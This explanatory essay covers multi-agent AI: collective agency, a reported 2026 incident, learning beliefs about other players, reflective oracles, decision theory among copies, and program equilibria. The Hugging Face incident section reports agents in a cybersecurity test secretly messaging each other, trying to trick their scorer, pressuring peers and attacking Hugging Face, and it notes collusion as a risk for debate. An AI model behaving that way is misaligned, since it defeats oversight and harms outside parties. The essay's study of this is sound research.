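Their test uses causal games, which are diagrams of strategic situations with squares for decisions, circles for chance events, diamonds for payoffs, and arrows for direct influence. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that generates its value. The mechanism for a decision is the player's policy. A second set of arrows shows which mechanisms would change if another mechanism changed. These arrows can form a loop because two players' policies usually depend on each other. A solution is a set of mutually consistent mechanisms. If every player's policy is a best response to the others, the solutions are the Nash equilibria.

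The second set of arrows matters because observed behaviour alone seldom reveals a goal. A program that has always charged $10 might follow a fixed rule, or it might maximise profit in a market where $10 has been the best price. A fall in demand would distinguish the two, because only the profit-maximiser would change its price.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function U and a notion of rationality R. Let a context c be one setting of all the other mechanisms, and let F(c) be the policy that a decision variable adopts in c. Let R(c) be the set of policies that a rational player with utility U could adopt in c. The variable is an agent if F(c) belongs to R(c) in every context. Under best-response rationality, the main notion in the paper, R(c) contains the policies that maximise expected U given c.

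Anything passes this test for some utility function. If U gives every outcome the same value, every policy maximises it, so even the fixed price rule is an agent. This description fits any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what the rule will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the fixed price rule, but a program that changes its prices erratically whenever the market changes still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. Calling something an agent is informative only if the utility function rules out some behaviour.

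### From several agents to one

To extend the definition to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two models of the same situation. The detailed model includes every member, and the simple model replaces the group with one decision-maker. A mapping τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. Another mapping, ω, translates changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every combination of changes y that ω covers,

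distribution of τ(outcomes) in the detailed model after y = distribution of outcomes in the simple model after ω(y).

A modeller can work out what all the members do after a change and then summarise the result, or summarise the change first and then work out what the single decision-maker does. The abstraction is valid only if both methods give the same answer and the two models also agree when nothing changes. The group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in a valid abstraction meets the definition of an agent.

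The paper's first example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a one-step version, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, the action affects whether the environment enters state 0 or state 1, and the state affects the chance of a reward of 1. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility rises as its squared error falls. Neither one's utility is the reward, and a standard graphical test suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, but the system as a whole seems to steer towards rewarding states.

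Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic minimises its error by predicting the expected reward, which is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for action 1. The actor therefore chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

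In both cases the actor does what a single agent maximizing the reward without a critic would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction, and the system as a whole is an agent whose utility is the reward. The result requires the critic to adjust to each change. If the critic were frozen, the actor would keep choosing action 1 after the swap. The one-agent model also has no critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic directly.

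### When a group is not a collective agent

Another result rules out some collective agents. A group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, the simple model keeps all the information about what the group observes, and some change in the detailed model produces each possible setting of the simple one. Since no member's policy differs between contexts, the group's policy cannot either. For example, under these conditions, a group of a hundred fixed price rules is not a profit-maximiser.

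Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate can fail if the debaters collude. Language models are a difficult case because a deployed model's weights stay fixed while its behaviour adapts to what it reads. The result does not apply if the modeller treats this adaptation as a change of policy. If the modeller instead treats it as a fixed policy responding to observations, the result could exclude even a well-organised team, as long as nobody retrains its members.

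A shared goal is not enough to make several agents one agent either. In an example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, both get 2 if they both choose 1, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If each plays a best response, (0,0) and (1,1) are both equilibria. A single agent picking both numbers would always choose (1,1), so the solutions differ and the pair is not a collective agent. But if each agent chooses as though it moved first and the other would then respond as well as possible, both choose 1, and the pair is a collective agent. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on the notion of rationality, even when the payoffs and actions stay the same. Instances of one model may have reason to treat each other's choices in yet another way, as the section on copies explains.

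### Countries as agents

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group behaves like one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its pollution level q, and each citizen has the utility aq − bq² − dQ², where Q is the total pollution of all five countries and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered individual citizens' values of a, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the citizens. They tried to predict this equilibrium from a model with only five players, one per country, each with a utility of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' preferences into the countries', and tested it on 500 new ones.

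The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any change in preferences.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

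The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to make honest reporting worthwhile and then maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so each country is exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's learning. There is no such proof for the median vote, so its low error is more informative.

Under the random-dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The five-player model does worse than the baseline, even though each country acts on consistent preferences once the rule has picked its dictator. A simple model that included the dictators' identities could predict the result exactly. A poor score therefore shows that one simple model fails, but another might succeed. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

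### Shared intentions

Many philosophers require more than predictable behaviour before they count a group as acting together. Michael Bratman, John Searle and Raimo Tuomela require shared intentions or joint commitments. For Bratman, each person must intend that they do the thing together, their plans for doing it must fit with one another, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. Two people carrying a piano downstairs usually meet these conditions, but a market does not, even though an economist may predict its prices well by treating it as a single optimiser.

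Christian List and Philip Pettit require less in *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, even if its members have no beliefs or desires in common. Suppose a three-person committee will fund a project only if it is both safe and useful. One member thinks it is both, one thinks it is safe but not useful, and one thinks it is useful but not safe. If the committee votes on each question separately, it finds the project safe and useful and funds it, although two of the three members oppose funding it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's account to AI and gives fully automated corporations as a possible example.

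The behavioural definition does not depend on how a group reaches its decisions, so an engineer can apply it to systems whose inner states nobody can interpret. But it can count a school of fish as a collective agent and exclude a committed but disorganised team, which makes it a poor guide to which groups deserve blame.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents were instances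 of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. A modeller could treat each of the two models as a player, each of the 1,200 agents as a player, or the whole group as a single player.

Much of the behaviour looks like that of a single organisation. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing plans. When a promising way into Hugging Face's systems appeared, over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board joined in. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin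 their own chances so that others could learn from the result.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence of a common goal than they appear. Many of the agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments chose not to run it when its turn came, because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

Other evidence counts against treating the swarm as a single agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part on ethical grounds. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives: 97 wanted information about or access to the scorer, 89 wanted solutions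 or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. The researchers did not check these classifications closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, emphasise that the swarm had a group identity, its own dialect and a merit-based hierarchy. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that such agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. A human tribe can have all these features and still consist of many players with different aims, so these features do not show how many players there were. The features and the agents' written appeals to one another to keep commitments fit the shared-intention accounts better.

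The behavioural definition also requires a utility function, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that the published accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have stopped once they had them, but they kept going, so a goal of passing the scorer as they imagined it fits better. If that was the goal, convincing the agents that no such check existed should have ended most of the attack.

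### Did the agents change, or was the swarm the problem?

The Cooperative AI Foundation offers two overlapping explanations of why the swarm behaved worse than its members might have alone. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members.

There is direct evidence that the agents influenced each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued because their peers were doing it.

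Selection probably also contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Nobody has shown that the agents were well aligned before they met, the same gap Großmann found in laboratory studies of groups.

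Agents can also cause great harm without a collective goal. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, divides it into four steps and concludes that the misaligned behaviours were egregious in combination, although some were not egregious individually.

Controlled comparisons could separate these explanations. Researchers could run the same model alone on the same impossible tasks, with the same total computing budget as the swarm. If lone agents attacked outsiders as often, the swarm would not be needed to explain their willingness to attack. Researchers could also give a lone agent a recorded message board with no live partners. If it behaved much worse than it did without the recording, reading the messages would be enough to change an agent's behavior.

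Showing that the swarm was itself an agent would take further tests. Researchers would have to vary what benefits the group separately from what benefits a member, for example by giving some members solvable tasks, and see whether those members kept working for the others. They could also remove the coordinators and see whether new ones took over and pursued the same aim. A one-player model would then have to predict the results about as well as a model of many agents influencing one another. Something like the removal of the coordinators happened by accident on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the main coordinators. The attack faded, but so many other agents had also stopped that it is hard to tell how much the coordinators mattered.

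On present evidence, selection and mutual influence explain most of what happened, and the claim that the swarm had a goal of its own is unproven. The available re-enactments mostly test how such groups begin. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) placed 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and left 35 of them without a key they needed. Of these, 11 posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read other agents' posts. The requests were harmless, but they show how quickly agents that start out separate can begin to take one another into account, which changes the game a designer has to specify.

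## What each player can believe about the others

To choose well against another player, an agent needs to predict what that player will do. If the other player is also choosing well, its choice depends on its prediction of the agent, which depends on the agent's prediction of it, and so on. A specification has to state what the players initially believe about one another, and this regress makes it hard to find beliefs that are accurate for both players.

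Matching pennies, played between a "matcher" and a "mismatcher", is a simple example of the problem. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. The matcher plays the move it predicts, so the two moves must be the same, but the mismatcher plays the opposite of what it predicts, so they must also be different. No such pair of programs can exist. If each program tries to predict by running the other's code, neither ever moves, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, in an endless loop, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

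Randomising removes the contradiction. In the game's equilibrium, both players toss fair coins, and each can correctly believe that the other does. This shows that accurate beliefs are possible, but not how the players would come to hold them. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that someone whose opponent has usually played rock might sensibly play paper.

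### The grain of truth

Players can form beliefs about each other by learning. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, and updates it after every move. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies such players in a game repeated forever. The players see every move, know their own payoffs and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If each prior gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using, a condition called a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

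The grain of truth can be small. Suppose the opponent always plays heads, and the player assigns a probability of 1% to this strategy and 99% to a fair coin. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely under "always heads" as under a fair coin, so after seeing them the player raises the probability of "always heads" to 91%. If that probability had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero after any number of heads.

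The condition is hard to meet because the opponent's strategy is a best response to the opponent's own prior. So each player's prior must give some probability to the best responses to the other player's prior. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs spread over that same class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The class contains a best response to any belief about which of its strategies the opponent is playing. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. One has no set round and defects only if the opponent does. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, a player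 only has to decide when to start defecting, and the class contains a strategy for every choice, including never.

Adding Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class breaks this property. With the payoffs from the first section and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose a player thinks its opponent is 70% likely to defect from round 2 onwards and 30% likely to be playing Tit-for-Tat. The player can cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. If the opponent defected in round 2, the player defects for good. If the opponent cooperated, it must be playing Tit-for-Tat, so the player cooperates from then on and accepts one round of retaliation. This plan is worth 16.94 in expectation, while the best strategy in the enlarged class is worth 16.77, so the best response now lies outside the class.

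### Why best responses leave the class

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this difficulty is general. One of its examples is repeated matching pennies with a class of three strategies: toss a fair coin every round, always play heads, or always play tails. Suppose each player gives each strategy a probability of one third.

With these beliefs, each of the three strategies earns the matcher 0 on average. The matcher can do better by watching the opponent's first move and then repeating it forever. From the second round on, the matcher wins every round if the opponent always plays the same side and breaks even if the opponent tosses a coin, so the plan earns an expected 2/3 a round. By the same reasoning, the mismatcher should watch the matcher's first move and then always play the opposite. Neither plan is in the class, so each player uses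 a strategy to which the other gave zero probability.

If both happen to open with heads, the matcher keeps playing heads and the mismatcher switches permanently to tails, so the matcher loses every round after the first. Since the matcher has seen both heads and tails, it has ruled out the two constant strategies and is certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. A million tails in a row would not change this belief. Every move is equally good against a coin, so continuing to play heads is still a best response to what the matcher believes.

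The problem can arise even when the players' interests don't conflict. Nachbar applies the same three strategies to a game in which both players want the coins to match. If their first moves differ, each can switch permanently to the other's first move, so the coins never match.

Adding the new strategies to the class does not solve the problem, because a best response to the larger class must be able to exploit them too, which makes it more complicated again. Adding every possible strategy guarantees that the class includes the best response, but then no player can learn to predict every strategy in it. For any prediction rule, some strategy plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. Against this strategy, the rule's forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

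Nachbar's theorem covers classes of strategies that are "neutral". Roughly, a neutral class does not depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike, and includes simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy with a randomising step, it must also include a pure strategy that makes only moves the randomising one might have made. Neutrality ensures that for any pure strategy in the matcher's class, the mismatcher's class contains one that beats it in every round. A matcher able to learn to predict that opponent would do better with another strategy, so no pure strategy in the class is a best response to beliefs that allow such learning. A randomising strategy is a best response only if the pure strategies it mixes are, so no randising strategy in the class is a best response to those beliefs either.

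However patient the players are, the result holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes (a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places). It also holds for any game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, if the players are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result. The theorem implies that open-mindedness is not enough to guarantee that learning succeeds, and that the players' beliefs must already fit together to some extent before the game begins.

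### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion without restricting the players' priors. In their example from *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, A and B play matching pennies for an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

Two accurate predictions of definite moves are impossible, as before, so at least one player must randomise. A strictly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. Suppose that after ten rounds B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will then randomise only if

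0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is the value B puts on each result. B's prediction can depend only on the moves so far and on B's initial beliefs, so there are finitely many predictions B could be making at this point. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. The same is true of A. In every round, then, at least one of the players is predicting badly.

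This argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove that the conclusion also holds for players who look ahead. Their theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium uses every action, with small random amounts added to the payoffs. Whatever learning rule the players use, with probability one some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

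The proof holds only for strictly rational players. It does not cover a player who chooses at random whenever two options are nearly equal in value, which lowers that player's payoff only slightly. An outside observer may also not notice the failure, because under some simple learning rules the players' long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium even though neither player can predict the other's next move.

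### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way around these obstacles in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle. A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and reports whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. T can itself consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must remain correct when programs act on them.

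Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore q = 1/2, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to randomise.

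The two predictors in matching pennies can now coexist. Each queries the oracle about whether the other is more likely to play heads than tails. The matcher then plays the likelier side, and the mismatcher plays the less likely side. If the mismatcher favoured heads, the matcher would always play heads, and the mismatcher would then always play tails, which is a contradiction. The other cases lead to similar contradictions, so both play heads with probability 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, because neither program contains a coin toss.

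Leike and colleagues used this device to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class: everything that a program with access to coin flips and a given reflective oracle can compute. The class includes every computable strategy, and they proved that it also contains the best responses to a broad range of priors over the class itself. To choose between actions a and b, an agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (V(a) − V(b))/2, where V is the expected value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle also settles exact ties, which a program that only estimated the two values could not reliably detect.

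A grain of truth is not always enough if the players do not know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players do not know they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each is nearly certain that departing from its routine would mean zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Both act optimally given their beliefs, and both priors contain the truth, but either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

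Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents do this in any computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of a best response approaches 1. They also stated that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game would converge. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, found that this claim had not been fully proved and supplied a proof.

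Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results do not apply. Nachbar's theorem requires a suitable pure strategy for every randomising one, but the new class contains randomising strategies that no pure strategy in it can replace. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that vary by arbitrary real amounts, which the new setting excludes. The oracle can also affect the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

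However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about itself and then do the opposite, and the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by answering randomly. The best available alternative is limit-computability, which Leike and colleagues proved for at least one reflective oracle. Their procedure takes the first k questions in a fixed list, runs the programs involved for k steps, looks for rough answers that are consistent so far, and backtracks if it later finds a conflict. Its answers eventually converge to the right ones, but a user can't tell at any stage how close they are.

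The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The shared oracle determines how the circular predictions are resolved for all players at once, which is part of what equilibrium does in the classical theory.

### Agents that also predict themselves

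In all of these models, an agent predicts everything except its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own future actions along with what they will observe. These agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues compare them to AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together.

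The change allows an agent's own choice to count as evidence about others. If two agents run on the same base model, or have arrived at similar solutions to the same task, what one does is evidence of what the other will do. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability s to the other agent being a copy that will make the same choice, and believes that an agent that isn't a copy will cooperate with probability c regardless of what it does itself. The expected payoff is 3s + 3(1 − s)c for cooperating and 1 + 3(1 − s)c for defecting. The terms with c cancel, so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/3. In the standard theory, it would defect even against an exact copy, because its own choice does not cause the other's. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence in this way, and the next section discusses that dispute.

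Meulemans and colleagues define two solution concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to the actual similarities between them. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and approach an embedded equilibrium under further conditions.

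The paper supplies the grain of truth by constructing the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The agents' prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior always expects some statistical dependence between its own behaviour and its surroundings. That dependence can be much smaller than 1/3, the value s must exceed for cooperation in the example above. The agents are also idealised, because no program can compute their prior exactly.

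A subjective embedded equilibrium puts few limits on what agents believe about actions they never take. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) stresses this point. It also proves that agents that learn from a predictive model of their own interactions are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if they settle at a point where their predictions are perfect. But in such an equilibrium, two copies of an agent could each believe that the other would defect even if they themselves cooperated. Both would then defect, all their predictions about actual play would be correct, and neither would discover the mistake.

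### Bounded agents and the choice of a prior

These constructions show that consistent beliefs over a rich class of strategies can exist, but a deployed system has to compute its beliefs in limited time. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to cover current systems. Language models do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected value, so Kang models them as agents that sample a guess about the opponent's strategy from their beliefs and respond to that guess. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium along the path the game takes, and supports the theory with simulations of five games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

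The proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent considers a finite set of possible opponent strategies, the true one is in the set, and the evidence eventually distinguishes it from the rest. The theorem also excludes games in which every player does worse by committing to a pure action that the opponent then answers optimally than by randomising. In matching pennies, for example, committing in this way yields −1, while randomising guarantees an average of 0. Kang shows that imprecise decision-making need not prevent convergence, but a developer would still have to show that the set its model considers includes the strategies of other companies' agents, which may be adapting to that model.

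Another approach is to let agents hold partial models of each other. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests using infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows such models. For example, an agent might believe that its opponent cooperates at least 60% of the time, without any belief about when. A partial model can be true even if the opponent's full strategy is too complicated for the agent to represent, so the approach is promising for agents of similar power.

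Even unlimited computing power would not determine which consistent beliefs the agents should start with. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that Thompson samplers need not converge to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on the samplers' priors and on chance.

The outcome depends on the players' priors even with only two possible strategies, one that cooperates until the opponent defects and one that always defects. Suppose each player assigns probability c to the other using the first strategy, and the discount factor is still 0.9. Cooperating at the start is worth 30c + 9(1 − c) and defecting is worth 13c + 10(1 − c), so a player cooperates if c is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. Two players who both start at 10% cooperate forever, while two who start at 5% defect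 forever. In both cases the priors contain a grain of truth, and the players soon predict each other perfectly. A designer who wants cooperation has to choose priors that lead to it, which is a form of equilibrium selection.

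## Decisions among copies and programs that can read each other

A payoff table lists the outcome of each pair of choices, but not whether a player may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. This omission rarely matters between people, who seldom reason similarly enough, but two instances of one AI model may make the same choice nearly every time. Designers can then agree on every payoff and still disagree about what a competent agent should do.

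### Causal and evidential decision theory

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section against a near-copy that makes the same choice as the agent with probability p. Under evidential decision theory, an action's value is the agent's expected payoff given that it takes that action. Cooperating is worth 3p, because the agent gets 3 if the near-copy matches it and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p, because the agent gets 1 if the near-copy matches it and 4 otherwise. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates if 3p > 4 − 3p, which means p > 2/3. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.3.

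Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. Because the players choose at the same time, the agent's action can't affect the near-copy's, and defecting remains the dominant action. An agent that follows the theory therefore defects even against a perfect copy, and the copy defects too.

The previous section gave a threshold of 1/3 for the same game, where s was the chance of facing a true copy and anyone else chose independently. If those others cooperate half the time, a 1/3 chance of facing a copy makes the overall chance of matching 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the two thresholds agree. But a specification that calls two agents "50% similar" needs to define the term, since an evidential reasoner would cooperate if it meant a 50% chance of facing a copy and defect if it meant a 50% chance of matching.

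The best argument for the causal answer imagines a friend who can see the near-copy's move and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise defecting whatever the near-copy does, so the agent may as well defect now. Causal theorists also give a medical example in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Giving up smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it wouldn't change one's genes, and it seems irrational to refuse a harmless pleasure just to get good news. Evidential theorists usually reply that people who feel the taste already have evidence that they carry the gene, and that deciding whether to smoke gives them no more.

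The best argument for the evidential answer is that its followers end up better off. Two evidential reasoners who know they are near-copies get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces a version of this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. That version compares the players to two good students who, given the same sum, must arrive at the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter later called such reasoning "superrationality".

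Philosophers know the dispute mainly from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box has an evidential value of $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. But the closed box's contents are already fixed, so whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. The debate continues, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses when each choice is right.

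The two sides disagree about what it means to do well. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that the field often leaves the standard unstated, and proposes comparing theories by what would happen if education or policy made a whole population follow one of them. A population of near-copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma would do better with the evidential rule, but a single agent that could change its own move while everything else stayed the same would do better by defecting.

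A designer has less reason to be torn, because installing a decision rule in many instances of a model causally affects what all of them do. Even a designer who reasons causally should therefore want instances that will meet each other to cooperate. This is no reason to install the same rule in agents that will mostly meet unrelated opponents, and it doesn't settle what an agent that is already running ought to do.

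### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each principal submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the program equilibrium in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither principal could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A principal who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. A causal reasoner can accept this reasoning, because submitting a different program would cause the opponent to act differently.

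CliqueBot is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that a pair will defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but somebody would have to know all the suitable partners in advance.

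### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about them. If everything Peano arithmetic proves about programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

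Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so neither seems able to go first. The result follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □X → X, where □X means "a proof of X exists", then it can prove X.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues' proof has five lines, each provable in Peano arithmetic.

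1. □A → B and □B → A. If a proof exists that one FairBot cooperates, the other finds it and cooperates.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This joins the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of a joint statement yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as X.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove that Ψ has a proof, and from this and Ψ it can prove C. By line 4, C is then true. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true, which is Ψ itself. This reasoning is a proof of Ψ, so C follows without either FairBot having to cooperate on trust.

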